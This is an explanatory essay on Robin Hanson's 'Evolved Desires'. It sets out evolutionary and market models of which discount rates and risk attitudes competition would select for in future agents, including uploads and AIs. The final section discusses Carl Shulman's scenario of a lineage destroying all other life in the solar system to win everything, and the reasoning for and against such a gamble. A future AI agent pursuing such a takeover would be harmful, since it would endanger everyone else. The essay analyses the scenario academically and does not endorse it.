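# Robin Hanson's "Evolved Desires": what competition would select for in future agents

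## The 2008 post, its question and its claim about patience

The economist Robin Hanson published *Evolved Desires* on the blog Overcoming Bias on 5 December 2008. The short essay is about what the inhabitants of the long-run future will want. Theorists had already worked out which preferences natural selection favours in simple models of living creatures, and Hanson proposed using their results as forecasts.

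Hanson begins with two kinds of future. In one, a singleton, meaning a single integrated power, decides the future of everything. In the other, which he calls competitive, several powers each choose how to perpetuate themselves. He wanted to help people choose between the two, which requires some idea of what life in each would be like. He thought the hardest thing to forecast was what creatures want. Competition makes this easier because some ways of perpetuating oneself leave more descendants and resources than others, so agents whose desires lead them to act in those ways will eventually make up most of the population. Someone who understands the selection process can then say something about those desires without knowing who the agents are or what they are made of. This method doesn't work for a singleton, because it has no rivals to displace it.

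Hanson wrote the post in late 2008, during a long debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about whether an AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, perhaps fast enough to take over the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, with guest contributions by James Miller and Carl Shulman, and includes "Evolved Desires" as chapter 40 (pages 303 to 313). In the post, Hanson argued directly against a claim by Shulman and others that evolved creatures would fight terrible wars over the solar system.

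Hanson makes three claims about the desires that selection produces. In all three, the unit is the lineage, meaning all the descendants or copies of an agent that carry its heritable traits, along with the resources they control.

- **Patience.** Creatures that reproduce sexually discount the future by one half per generation. Creatures that reproduce asexually have no such discount.
- **Independent risks.** Some risks fall separately on each member of a lineage, and their effects average out over a large one. Creatures should tolerate these easily.
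- **Shared risks.** Other risks strike all members together and so move the lineage's total. Creatures should be quite averse to these.

On this view, a creature could be terrified of a global catastrophe, mildly concerned about car accidents, and indifferent to a tournament among its relatives, where one relative's loss is another's gain.

The claims about risk use the economist's idea of a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. An agent ranks gambles by the probability-weighted average of those numbers. Suppose an agent owns 100 units of a resource and can toss a fair coin that will either double or halve them. It ends with 200 or 50, which is 125 on average. A risk-neutral agent ranks gambles only by their average outcome, so it would choose the toss even over a guaranteed 124. An agent with logarithmic preferences averages the logarithms of the outcomes. Doubling adds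 about 0.69 to the logarithm of its holdings and halving subtracts the same amount, so it values the toss the same as keeping its 100 units. It refuses the toss if halving is even slightly more likely than doubling. Hanson holds that selection favours logarithmic preferences about shared risks, and Shulman disagreed. The claim about patience is based on kinship instead.

### One half per generation

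A discount rate is the rate at which an agent values a benefit less the later it comes. Hanson's figure comes from the choice facing a woman who can use a resource now, to help her own reproduction, or save it for a generation. By then she will be too old to have children, so the resource can only help her relatives. Each of her children has a one-half chance of carrying any given rare gene of hers. If one such gene inclines its bearers to save, on average only half of what they save will help other bearers of the gene. For saving to help the gene spread as much as using the resource now, the resource must at least double in a generation. It must quadruple over two generations and grow sixteenfold over four.

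With generations of 25 years, doubling per generation comes to about 2.8% a year. The derivation matches one by the anthropologist Alan Rogers. Rogers (1994), in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, looked for the point at which a gene for saving neither gains nor loses ground, and arrived at a yearly rate of

(ln 2) / T + p

where T is the length of a generation and p the growth rate of the population. Growth enters because a birth in a larger population is a smaller share of the whole, so later births count for less. Rogers took a generation of 28.9 years, from records of Taiwan in 1906, and growth near zero, since human numbers hardly rose for most of prehistory. That gave 2.4% a year, which he found in reasonable agreement with long-run real interest rates.

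The 2 in the formula appears only because a child is half related to its parent. If the child were an exact copy, the relatedness would be 1, and the first term would vanish because the logarithm of 1 is zero. In *Evolved Desires*, both sexual creatures and those that copy themselves discount for population growth, but only the sexual ones also discount for kinship.

An example shows why Hanson expects this to give asexual creatures a substantial advantage. Suppose an asset yields 2% a year and both populations stay constant. One unit grows to about 7.2 units in a century. The sexual reproducer values those units at one sixteenth, or 0.45, so it prefers to consume the unit today, while the copier counts all 7.2 and saves. The sexual reproducer's choice is correct by the evolutionary standard that shaped it, but if both continue this way, the copier's lineage will end up with most of the capital.

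### The forecast of 1997

Hanson (1997) had already made this forecast in *Evolved Preferences*, a mailing-list message of 15 April that asked whether our descendants will want what we want. He drew on two papers. Hansson and Stuart (1990), in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, modelled how preferences are selected in a population as large as its environment can sustain. In 1992, Lawrence Blume and David Easley studied which investors survive in a market and found that selection favours, among other things, maximal patience. Hanson concluded that as people find better ways than sex to exchange information, the future should belong to "very patient risk-averse asexual Bayesians" (Bayesians revise their beliefs by the rules of probability).

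Hanson credited Hansson and Stuart with two findings that match Rogers's paper instead, the factor of two per generation and the finding that young men discount the future far more heavily than children or men over 35. Neither fits Hansson and Stuart's model. Its individuals live for a single period, as Chu, Chien and Lee (2008) explain in *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers*, so they cannot differ in age, and Rogers notes that the model treats parents and offspring as genetically identical. Hansson and Stuart found that selected agents act as if they were maximizing the undiscounted sum of well-being per head over present and future generations. The implied discount rate is the long-run growth rate of the population, which they put between zero and a few per cent a year from European figures since 1500, according to the summary in Collins (2013),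 *Natural selection and saving*. The misattribution does not weaken Hanson's forecast, because a model with identical parents and offspring is in effect a model of asexual reproduction and so supports the patience he predicted for copiers.

The message reminded one reader of the ancient, patient, curious beings of science fiction. Hanson (1997) replied in *Re: Evolved Preferences* that such beings lack the very rapid growth the models imply, and that grey goo (runaway self-replicating machinery) would be a closer match. Patience here means a readiness to reinvest and has little to do with calm.

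Another reader, McCluskey (1997), also writing in *Re: Evolved Preferences*, doubted that asexual reproduction would win at all. He argued that DNA had always been able to reproduce asexually, and that sexual reproduction evolved because it adapts better, although it takes more resources. He also questioned what a count of copies measures, since a trillion copies of himself, isolated inside experiments, would dominate any average but have no effect on society. Hanson partly meets this second objection in the 2008 post, where he counts the resources a lineage controls as well as its members. He had answered the first objection the day after McCluskey raised it (Hanson 1997). He argued that until recently organisms had almost nothing to invest in for the long term except children, so asexual reproducers gained little from their longer horizon. He added that sex had been the only effective way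 to pass on information about how to build a better organism, whereas uploads (minds running as software) and AIs may be able to buy and sell designs for their parts.

A day later, Hanson (1997) narrowed the claim to values. Beliefs and knowledge can still come from many sources, and only basic values need to pass whole from one parent. This is a good answer to McCluskey if values can stay fixed while an agent replaces all its other parts with better ones. Hanson suggested that values might settle because there are far fewer possible basic values than possible beliefs about facts, but he did not show that values and beliefs can be kept separate.

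The discount also depends on how faithful the copying is. Hanson applied the reasoning to memes, ideas that spread from mind to mind. If a meme has a 10% chance of living on in a given future host, a sacrifice for that host must bring a tenfold return, which is a steeper discount than any gene's. Or suppose an agent hands its resources to a successor every month and disappears, and each successor has a 99% chance of keeping the relevant trait. By Rogers's formula, that gives a discount of about 12% a year, over four times the rate for sexual reproducers with 25-year generations. Copying therefore favors patience only where values survive it nearly intact, or where the original stays around to use the resources itself.

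### What later work keeps and changes

Rogers's weight of one half on a child has held up well, but the interest rate he drew from it has not. Six months before Hanson's post, Robson and Szentes (2008), in a comment on *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, objected that Rogers's calculation relies on a mother saving for the day when her newborn daughter reaches the mother's present age. For a mother of 20, that means a wait of 20 years, and the half-weight implies a rate of about 3.5% a year; for a mother of 30, it implies about 2.3%. No single interest rate can equal both, so most mothers will save nothing for that date. Rogers also valued all offspring alike, although a daughter with a large inheritance has better prospects than her sister without one. In Robson and Szentes's example, the rate of exchange between present and future depends on how food affects survival at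 each age, and is generally not a factor of two.

*The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference* (Robson, Szentes and Iantchev, 2012) later challenged Hanson's inference more directly by comparing a species that reproduces sexually with one that does not. Parents in its model divide resources between their own survival and that of their newborns. Sex halves the weight on the newborns, as Hanson says, so parents devote more to themselves, and survival rises at every adult age and falls for every newborn. But an adult who is more likely to be alive next year has more reason to care about next year, so sex may well make creatures more patient. The model shows that being only half related to one's children is not enough to make a parent impatient, though it does not refute Hanson on the case that matters most for him, savings that reach a child decades later, because it leaves them out.

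Most recent models drop the half-weight and derive the discount rate from death and growth. In *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, Robson and Samuelson (2009) found that selection favours discounting at the mortality rate plus the population growth rate when all risks are independent, and at a higher rate when members of the population share the risks to their survival. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) also add mortality and growth in *Why wait?*, a synthesis of work on waiting in biology, economics and machine learning. They note that for artificial agents trained by reward (reinforcement learning), impatience is set by a discount factor that engineers choose mostly for computational convenience. In a competitive future, selection would start from those discount factors.

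Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, estimate the discount rate without the half-weight for hunter-gatherers. If women bear daughters at a rate of 0.15 a year from age 15 to 45 and nobody dies before then, the population grows by about 5.5% a year. Actual growth over 1.8 million years was close to zero, so deaths must have cancelled nearly all of this growth. Ordinary mortality of about 2% a year is too low to do that alone, but it can when combined with rare shared disasters, such as one that has a 1% chance of happening each year and leaves 3% of people alive. Under these conditions, selection favours a discount rate equal to the growth rate without deaths, 5.5%. That is about twice Hanson's figure for sexual reproducers, and it comes from a model in which every parent reproduces asexually.

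Whether future copiers would inherit this impatience depends on what happens to an agent's resources when it dies. In Robson and Robalino's model, a person has to be alive to benefit from food at a later age. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, consider a dynasty whose members value their heirs' consumption as much as their own. If births replace deaths, the discount rate no longer includes individual mortality, only the yearly risk that everyone dies at once. They then repeat the calculation from the standpoint of a gene. Because sexual reproduction passes on only half of a parent's genome, a birth no longer makes up for a death, and some of the impatience returns, much as Hanson argued. A lineage of faithful copies that leave their resources to one another is closer to the dynasty. If its numbers held steady, it would have little reason to discount the future except for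 the risk of a disaster that destroys every copy at once.

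## Why selection treats shared and independent risks differently

Hanson's two claims about risk depend on whether members of a lineage share the same luck or each have their own. The computer engineer Wei Dai illustrated the difference with an example in the comments on *Evolved Desires*. Members of an asexual species live through 3,000 periods. In each period, a member can play safe and leave 100 offspring, or gamble and leave either 1 or 1,000 with equal probability. The gamble yields 500.5 offspring on average, about five times as many as the safe choice.

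Suppose each gambler tosses its own coin, so the risk is independent. In a large lineage of gamblers, about half win in each period, and the lineage grows about 500-fold. A lineage that plays safe grows only 100-fold and soon makes up a negligible part of the population. The gamblers' individual losses hardly affect the spread of the trait, because the winners carry it too. Selection therefore favours risk-neutral members.

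Now suppose that one coin flip per period determines the outcome for all the gamblers, as in Dai's own version, so the whole lineage multiplies by 1 or by 1,000. It will win about 1,500 times in 3,000 periods and reach a size of about 10^4500, while the safe lineage reaches 10^6000. The gamblers need 2,000 wins to catch up, and the chance of that is below 1 in 10^72. Their typical growth factor is only about 31.6 per period, the geometric mean of the two outcomes (the square root of 1 × 1,000).

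The gamblers nevertheless have the larger average size, about 10^8098. Nearly all of that average comes from histories in which they win about 2,997 times out of 3,000, and the chance of that is roughly 1 in 10^893. Dai accepted that selection favours logarithmic preferences here if "selects for" refers to the lineage that almost certainly ends up larger. He set aside the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, under which the very rare histories might also count.

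### Sinn's proof

Sinn (2003), in *Weber's Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences*, proved the general result for shared risks. In his model two lineages, A and B, choose in each period from the same set of gambles. Each gamble is a probability distribution over the growth factor Q. Sinn assumes that Q is always above zero, so neither lineage can die out, and that luck in one period is independent of luck in any other. Within a lineage, all members get the same result. After T periods a lineage that began with size G_0 has size

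G_T = G_0 × Q_1 × Q_2 × … × Q_T

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln G_T = ln G_0 + ln Q_1 + ln Q_2 + … + ln Q_T

Good and bad luck largely cancel in a long sum of independent terms, so the lineage with the higher average of ln Q will almost certainly outgrow its rival. Sinn wanted to show the stronger result that the rival's share of the population shrinks toward zero.

Let A always choose the gamble with the highest average ln Q, and let B's choices fall short of that average by at least γ + ε in every period, where γ and ε are small positive numbers. Sinn then defines

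X = ln(size of A / size of B) − εT

On average X is at least γT + c, where c reflects the lineages' starting sizes. If one period adds at most δ to the variance of X, then T independent periods add at most δT. Chebyshev's inequality limits how often a random quantity can fall far from its average. Once γT + c is positive, it gives

P(X ≤ 0) ≤ δT / (γT + c)²

The numerator grows in proportion to T and the denominator in proportion to T², so the probability goes to zero. Whenever X is above zero, the ratio of B's size to A's is below e^(−εT), which also goes to zero. So A almost certainly takes over the population.

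With Dai's numbers, the safe lineage gains an average of 0.5 per period on the gamblers in base-10 logarithms, with a standard deviation of 1.5. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that the gamblers have caught up after T periods is at most 9/T, or 0.3% after 3,000 periods. The true chance is far smaller, but the inequality holds for any distribution with a finite variance.

The published proof contains a slip. In equations 11 and 18, Sinn limits the variance of the difference between the two growth factors. But X consists of logarithms, so the limit has to apply to the difference between ln Q for A and ln Q for B. The printed condition can hold when the correct one fails if growth factors can fall very close to zero. Suppose A shrinks by 39% in every period. B keeps its size, except that in period t it has a 1 in t² chance of shrinking by a factor of e^(t²). The average of ln Q is then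 −0.5 for A and −1 for B, and the printed condition holds, so the proof implies that A wins. But the expected number of disasters B ever suffers is less than two, and after the last one A keeps shrinking while B does not, so B ends up larger. With the condition on the logarithms the proof is sound, and Dai's example satisfies it easily.

Sinn explains why repetition does not make risk-neutrality safe here, though it often does elsewhere. Gains can offset losses across many independent gambles within one period because their results add up, but results in successive periods multiply, so a loss leaves the lineage smaller in every later period than it would otherwise have been. He also thought that members of a large gene pool could be nearly risk-neutral about independent risks, which might help explain why people leave so many personal risks uninsured. Hanson had drawn the same distinction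 in 1997.

Deriving logarithmic preferences about resources also requires assuming that offspring increase in proportion to resources. Sinn notes that where fertility limits how many offspring a rich parent can have, selection favours more caution at high wealth.

### Lineages that divide their bets

Sinn compares lineages whose members all make the same choice, but in Dai's example a lineage can do better if some members gamble on the shared coin and the rest play safe. If a fraction a of them gamble, the lineage multiplies by 100 + 900a after a win and by 100 − 99a after a loss. The typical growth factor is the square root of the product of these two factors, and it is highest when about 45% gamble. The lineage then multiplies by about 505 after a win or 55 after a loss, so it typically grows by a factor of 167 per period, compared with 100 for a lineage that always plays safe. After 3,000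 periods the mixed lineage has typically grown to 10^6671.

Heller and Nehama (2023), in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*, worked out when a lineage grows fastest by having some members gamble and others play safe. Everyone should play safe only if the gamble's average is no higher than the safe number. Everyone should gamble only if the gamble's harmonic mean (one divided by the average of one over each outcome) is at least as high as the safe number. Dai's gamble has a harmonic mean of about 2 and an average of 500.5, so a mixed lineage grows fastest whenever the safe number is between the two. If every member had logarithmic preferences, they would instead all switch from gambling to safety at the same point, when the safe number passed 31.6.

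A lineage can achieve the right mix if its members differ in their attitudes to risk. Economists measure these attitudes with a coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is 0 for risk-neutrality and 1 for logarithmic preferences. Heller and Nehama simulated 10.7 million choices between a safe option and a shared gamble. Populations with coefficients spread evenly between 0 and 2 fell 0.14% short of the best possible growth factor. Populations whose members all had logarithmic preferences fell 2.1% short, and risk-neutral populations fell 7.7% short. In Dai's example, about 40% of a population with evenly spread coefficients would gamble, and the population would typically grow 166.6-fold per period, against a maximum of 167.3.

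This changes what Hanson's claim about shared risks predicts for individual members. They need not have logarithmic preferences, and some may be quite bold. The logarithm is still the right standard for the lineage's total, since the best mix maximizes the average logarithm of total growth.

The mix can last only if bold parents also have timid offspring and timid parents also have bold ones. If bold parents had only bold offspring, the bold would form a separate lineage with typical growth of 31.6, and Sinn's theorem implies that they would disappear. Heller and Nehama therefore assume that a single genotype produces the whole range of attitudes. Exact copies would need another way to produce the mix, such as a rule that each copy gambles with a 45% chance. If each member could divide its own resources between the two options, no such mechanism would be needed, because an agent with logarithmic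 preferences would put 45% of its resources into the gamble.

### Whether large lineages still share risks

Dai accepted Sinn's mathematics but doubted that it applied to many real risks. In Sinn's model, members share the same luck however numerous they become, whereas a real lineage spreads to new places and new ways of living as it grows. Dai imagined populations that split in two whenever they reach a certain size, after which each half has its own luck. A large lineage then consists of many populations facing independent risks, so its members have no more reason for caution than if each member's risk were independent. The only ancestral risks he could think of that would still be shared were events such as a supernova or a huge asteroid strike, which caution would not have helped anyone survive.

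Splitting a shared risk between even two groups can greatly raise typical growth. If the gamblers in Dai's example form two equal groups with separate coins, and even out their numbers after each period, their typical growth per period rises from 31.6-fold to about 126-fold, which beats the safe lineage. With ten groups it is about 470-fold. These gains depend on evening out the numbers. Otherwise each group typically grows 31.6-fold, and the total grows little faster, because the luckier group soon contains nearly everyone.

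Heller and Robson (2020), in *Evolution, Heritable Risk, and Skewness Loving*, found the same problem in simulations of 3,000 agents divided among 300 dynasties. Each dynasty had a birth rate of either 0% or 2% a year, which changed occasionally for all its members at once, and everyone faced a death rate of 1.4%. When agents rarely moved between dynasties, a couple of lucky dynasties came to hold most of the population. A change in one of their birth rates then affected much of the population at once, and the population eventually died out. In a run where moves were a quarter as frequent as changes of birth rate, no dynasty held more than about 10% of the population, which grew at close to the predicted 0.014% a year.

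Dai's populations avoid this problem because a successful one keeps splitting into parts that face independent risks. His objection is therefore strong for lineages whose successful branches disperse in this way, but weaker for lineages whose branches still share risks after they spread, as when every branch inherits the same technique. For example, copies of one piece of software would share its flaws wherever they ran.

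Hanson replied that any risk can be divided into a shared part and an independent part, and that preferences can treat the two differently. Suppose good and bad weather are equally likely, and members of a lineage average 300 offspring in good weather and 40 in bad, with individual results also varying by luck. In a large lineage the individual luck averages out, so the lineage grows by a factor of 300 or 40. The typical growth factor is about 110, so this gamble is slightly better than a safe 100. The rule is to average over individual luck first, and then average the logarithm of the result over the weather.

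Dai had complained that if risks are sometimes shared and sometimes independent, agents would need a utility function that changed with their estimate of the correlation, which he thought stretched the concept of a utility function too far. He preferred to say that selection shapes strategies, and gave the example of an investor who has one utility function over income and judges each investment by its effect on the whole. Hanson's division fits this comparison well, because an agent can have a single logarithmic preference over its lineage's total and derive from it both caution about shared risks and indifference to independent ones. Hanson's reply leaves open how much of the risk is shared. If Dai is right that dispersal removes most shared risk, Hanson's claim remains true but applies to few decisions.

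Whether selection treats shared and independent risks differently also depends on the timing of reproduction. Robson and Robalino describe a model by Roberto Robatto and Balázs Szentes in which births and deaths occur continuously and do not depend on age. If a shared risk makes a lineage grow at 1% a year half of the time and at 3% the other half, its long-run growth is 2%, the same as with independent risks of the same size. The two kinds of risk generally have different effects when fertility or mortality depends on age, for instance if individuals must mature before they reproduce.

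Software minds that could copy themselves instantly might have no such delay, which would weaken the case for caution about risks to their speed of reproduction, but not about sudden losses. A shared disaster that kills half of a lineage once a century on average reduces long-run growth by about 0.69 percentage points a year. Independent risks that kill the same fraction of members at the same average rate reduce it by only 0.5 percentage points.

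There is some experimental evidence that people treat the two kinds of risk differently. Robson and Robalino report a 2024 study in which subjects chose how many boxes to stack, up to 50, before a laser fired at a random height. Subjects earned money for each box if the laser missed the stack and nothing if it hit. A risk-neutral subject would stack 25, and subjects playing alone stacked 19.5 on average. They took slightly less risk when the same laser also decided the earnings of 30 other people, even if their own choice had no effect on those people. The difference was about as large as the usual difference between men and women. This result agrees with the theory, but it comes from small groups of people playing for money and provides little evidence of how strongly selection would act on a lineage.

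### Selection among investors

Gains and losses multiply over time for investors who reinvest their wealth, as they do for lineages. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, warn that their market models are not biological, since wealth moves between traders and markets have no equivalent of genetic transmission. But Hanson counts the resources a lineage controls as part of its success, so the results are relevant to his forecast.

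Their 1992 paper supports logarithmic preferences. In its model, traders save a fraction of their wealth each period and divide the savings among securities that each pay out in one possible state of the world. Suppose a coin that lands heads 60% of the time decides the state. One trader puts 60% of her savings on heads and 40% on tails. Another saves at the same rate but puts 80% of his savings on heads and 20% on tails. Whatever the prices, her wealth relative to his falls by a quarter after heads and doubles after tails. The natural logarithm of this change averages about 0.105, so her relative wealth typically grows by 11% per toss.

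The losing trader may overestimate the chance of heads, or he may know the odds and be more willing to take risks. According to *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007), the trader who eventually owns everything in such a market acts as if he had logarithmic preferences, correct beliefs and at least as much patience as any rival's saving implies. Rational traders with other attitudes to risk can lose to traders whose rules are not rational.

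These results compare traders with fixed rules for saving. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, let traders choose how much to save, and found that among equally patient traders, those who predict accurately prosper most. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to any allocation in which no trader could gain without another losing. In the economies they studied, survival depends only on traders' patience and beliefs, and not on their attitudes to risk.

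When markets are complete, traders can buy claims on every possible event. They trade until the values they put on one more unit of consumption, weighted by their patience and beliefs, stand in a fixed ratio. Suppose two traders are equally patient and have the same correct beliefs. If one trader's consumption fell towards zero, she would value an extra unit immensely and, because the ratio is fixed, so would the other trader. Both would then be close to starvation, which cannot happen if total resources never fall below some positive level. So both survive, however much their attitudes to risk differ. But if one trader is less patient, the ratio of their unweighted values shifts against him every period until he has almost nothing left.

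Sinn's lineages have no such protection, because they put all their resources into growth and bear all the gains and losses from their own gambles. A cautious trader can make up for slow-growing investments by consuming less. In a future with complete markets and limited total resources, selection would still favour the patience Hanson predicted, but it would not favour logarithmic preferences over others.

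Attitudes to risk can matter again when markets are incomplete. Blume and Easley give an example in which overoptimistic traders push up the price of an asset. Traders with correct beliefs respond by consuming more and saving less, and as a result they disappear from the market. Sandroni found that traders who combine logarithmic preferences with correct beliefs have an advantage even in incomplete markets. Incomplete markets are probably the more relevant case for rival powers, because a claim that pays out after a catastrophe is worth little unless someone is left who is able and willing to honour it.

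## Whether a lineage would gamble everything on one victory

Hanson and Carl Shulman disagreed about whether a lineage would gamble everything on one victory. On his blog Reflective Disequilibria, in November 2008, Shulman imagined a lineage that destroys all other life in the solar system before any rival's colonization probes can escape. The winner could then spread unopposed as far as physics allows. Shulman assumed current physics, so the resources within reach are enormous but finite. He expected evolved lineages to value their share of these resources almost linearly, so that twice the share is worth about twice as much. In the passage that *Evolved Desires* quotes, he values a 1% chance of total victory the same as a peaceful division, without losses, among 100 equal lineages.

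A lineage with linear preferences would risk everything on a war only if the war raised its expected holdings. Suppose 100 equally strong lineages each hold 1% of everything and fight until one has it all. Each has a 1% chance of winning, so war is worth no more to it than peace, and less if the fighting destroys anything. But if striking first raises a lineage's chance to 2%, war is worth twice as much to it as peace, even though it will probably die. A lineage with logarithmic preferences would need far better odds. If defeat would leave it a billionth of what it has, victory adds 2 to the base-10 logarithm of its holdings and defeat subtracts 9, so it fights only if its chance of winning is above 9 in 11, or about 82%. If defeat means extinction, it never fights, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

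### Hanson's formula

Hanson asked Shulman to imagine creatures that care only about their lineage's fraction of the Hubble volume (roughly, the observable universe) in a trillion years. Their success over that time is the product of the growth factors of many short periods. Hanson claimed that whatever such creatures feel about risk in the final outcome, their preferences over each growth factor quickly approach the logarithm as the number of periods grows. The battle for the solar system would be one period among many, and even creatures with linear final preferences would be cautious about it. He put this as a formula:

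U(r_1 × r_2 × … × r_N) = u(r_1) + u(r_2) + … + u(r_N)

U is the agent's final preferences, r_t is the growth factor in period t, and u is its per-period preferences. If luck and choices in different periods are independent, the agent best satisfies U by picking the gamble with the highest average u(r) in each period. Hanson held that for most U, u is close to the logarithm when the number of periods, N, is large.

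In the comments on Overcoming Bias, Wei Dai pointed out that the formula fails if U(x) = x. Doubling the first growth factor then doubles the left side but adds to the right side an amount that does not depend on the other factors, so the two sides cannot stay equal. The formula holds for all growth factors only if U is logarithmic. Setting every factor but one to 1 shows that U and u differ only by a constant. Setting every factor but two to 1 then shows that, apart from a constant, U turns products into sums, and the only continuous functions that do this are multiples of the logarithm.

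Hanson's claim could still be true of choices, if agents with all sorts of final preferences came to choose like logarithmic agents when many periods lay ahead. But linear agents do not. When periods are independent, the average of a product is the product of the averages:

E[r_1 × … × r_N] = E[r_1] × … × E[r_N]

An agent with U(x) = x picks the gamble with the highest average growth factor in every period, however many periods it expects. Dai used his 3,000-period example to illustrate this, since such an agent would gamble every time.

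Some agents are permanently more cautious than logarithmic ones. One example is an agent with U(x) = −1/x that chooses in each period between a sure growth factor of 2 and an even chance of 1 or 5. Because the reciprocal of a product is the product of the reciprocals, this agent minimizes the average of 1/r in every period, where r is the growth factor. It always takes the sure 2, since that average is 0.5 for the sure option and 0.6 for the gamble. A logarithmic agent gambles, because the gamble's typical growth factor is the square root of 5, about 2.24. After 1,000 periods the gambler is ahead in all but about one history in 200,000. The cautious agent still prefers the sure option because the few histories with very little growth dominate its expected utility, just as the few with enormous growth dominate the linear agent's.

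The economist Paul Samuelson had made the same criticism of investment theory in 1971. His paper, reprinted as Samuelson (2011), *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, covers all final preferences of the form x^γ/γ with nonzero γ, including those of the linear agent (γ = 1) and the cautious one (γ = −1). For all of them, maximizing typical growth is the wrong policy over any number of periods and never becomes a good approximation to the right one. Samuelson accepted that maximizing typical growth makes a higher final total virtually certain, but argued that this is a different goal from maximizing the average of U.

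Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, defends the logarithmic rule for practical investing but accepts this mathematics. He recounts Samuelson's example of an asset that is equally likely to quadruple or fall to a quarter of its value. An investor with U(x) = −1/x puts two ninths of her wealth in it, a logarithmic investor puts in half, and one whose U is the square root of wealth puts in everything. These fractions do not converge, however often they repeat the investment. Ziemba also reports 1,000 simulated runs of 700 favourable bets, each run starting with 1,000 dollars. Under the logarithmic rule, 166 runs ended above 100,000 dollars and 84 lost more than half the money. When the stakes were halved, which is roughly what the −1/x investor would choose, only 1 run ended above 100,000 dollars and 10 lost more than half.

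Ziemba quotes a solution from the economist Harry Markowitz. If an investor cares about the growth rate rather than final wealth, the logarithmic rule is best in the long run, because average growth rates settle down over many periods. But Hanson's creatures care about their final fraction of the universe. Growing by a factor of 2.02 per period instead of 2 hardly changes the growth rate, yet after 1,000 periods it makes a lineage about 21,000 times larger.

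A long future removes some differences between agents. Huberman and Ross (1983), in *Portfolio Turnpike Theorems, Risk Aversion, and Regularly Varying Utility Functions*, showed, with some qualifications, that an investor's best policy converges as the horizon lengthens if and only if relative risk aversion converges as wealth increases. Growth makes final wealth very large, so only the shape of the utility function U at large wealth matters. An agent with U(x) = log(1000 + x) is nearly risk-neutral about small amounts, but with a distant enough horizon it behaves as if it had logarithmic utility from the start. An agent with U(x) = x + 1000 log x has nearly logarithmic preferences about small amounts, but becomes risk-neutral as the horizon lengthens. Dybvig, Rogers and Back (1999), in *Portfolio Turnpikes*, add that the convergence is often too slow to be relevant.

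These results hold only if wealth can keep growing, but in Shulman's universe it has an upper limit. Samuelson found that when U is bounded above and finite at zero, the best policy changes with wealth. It is usually bolder than the logarithmic rule when the agent is poor and more cautious when it is rich. The simplest case is an agent that cares only about reaching a target size. With one period left, it takes the guaranteed doubling from the example above if that is enough, but gambles if it needs to grow fivefold. *Can You Do Better Than Kelly in the Short Run?*, by Browne, studies investors with such targets, whose best policy depends on their wealth and the time left.

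### The missing history of last battles

Hanson also argued from evolutionary history, without relying on the formula. Even if a lineage somehow knew that the battle for the solar system was the last extinction risk it would ever face, selection could not have given it a special attitude to such a battle, because no earlier last battles had weeded out creatures with the wrong attitude. Hanson thought that an intelligence working out its very long-term preferences from its short-term ones would most naturally have logarithmic preferences on every timescale.

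Shulman replied that foresighted agents who directly want total reproductive success would imitate whatever short-term preferences work best, so selection would not remove these agents. When circumstances changed, they could adapt without waiting for mutation and selection. Hanson answered that Shulman was assuming he knew which attitude to risk counts as wanting "total success". If selection favours logarithmic preferences on every timescale where it operates, those preferences might be the true version of wanting total success.

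Yudkowsky accepted that linear and logarithmic agents would make the same logarithmic choices along the way, but argued against Hanson that logarithmic final preferences would therefore bring no advantage. "Evolution requires visible differences of behavior on which to operate," he wrote in a comment that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint. Hanson took a similar view years later in *On Evolved Values*.

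Yudkowsky's principle is right, but a linear agent keeps accepting shared gambles that a logarithmic agent refuses. Selection can act on that difference, and by Sinn's theorem the linear lineage almost certainly dwindles relative to the other. Because the formula fails, Hanson can't argue that linear creatures would act cautiously, but he can argue that few of them would probably be left after many shared gambles. Yudkowsky's principle still applies to choices no ancestor faced. A lineage could be logarithmic about every ordinary gamble and linear about a last battle, and past selection would not have removed it. Hanson's historical argument therefore leaves Shulman without evolutionary grounds for expecting linearity in that battle, but it gives no firm grounds for expecting caution either.

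Yudkowsky also doubted that growth would always be multiplicative. Suppose a lineage of a million can take a gamble with even odds of squaring its numbers, to a trillion, or shrinking to their square root, a thousand. An agent that values the logarithm of its numbers would accept, because the base-10 logarithm would rise by 6 or fall by 3. But one squaring and one square root cancel out, so a lineage that keeps accepting typically doesn't grow. Hanson agreed that Yudkowsky was probably right about such cases.

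Yudkowsky's other example was a contract in which a small lineage gives an intergalactic Warren Buffett 10% of its resources now, in return for a promise to spend the same amount on recreating copies of it in a billion years. He thought linear agents might come to outnumber other agents through such deals, because they want numbers. This deal seems to suit logarithmic agents better. A linear agent that expects its resources to grow on average would lose by getting back only the same amount in a billion years, whereas a logarithmic agent would gain a guarantee against ending with nothing. Hanson replied that nobody had yet analysed non-multiplicative worlds and that the world so far had been "pretty multiplicative".

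### Gambles that risk extinction

Sinn treats extinction separately from his theorem and concludes that selection favors survival first and growth second, with no trade-off between them. If a lineage takes a 1% risk of extinction in every period, it will eventually die out however fast it grows. It has about a 37% chance of lasting 100 periods and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting 1,000.

Shulman objected that this argument depends on endless trials, while he was discussing a finite future with a limit on what anyone can gain. He was right about small risks that a lineage takes only once. Suppose a single gamble carries a 1% chance of extinction and otherwise multiplies the lineage by 100. In 99 histories out of 100, lineages that accept it end up a hundred times larger than lineages that started at the same size and refused. A finite history of selection would not produce creatures that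 refuse every such gamble.

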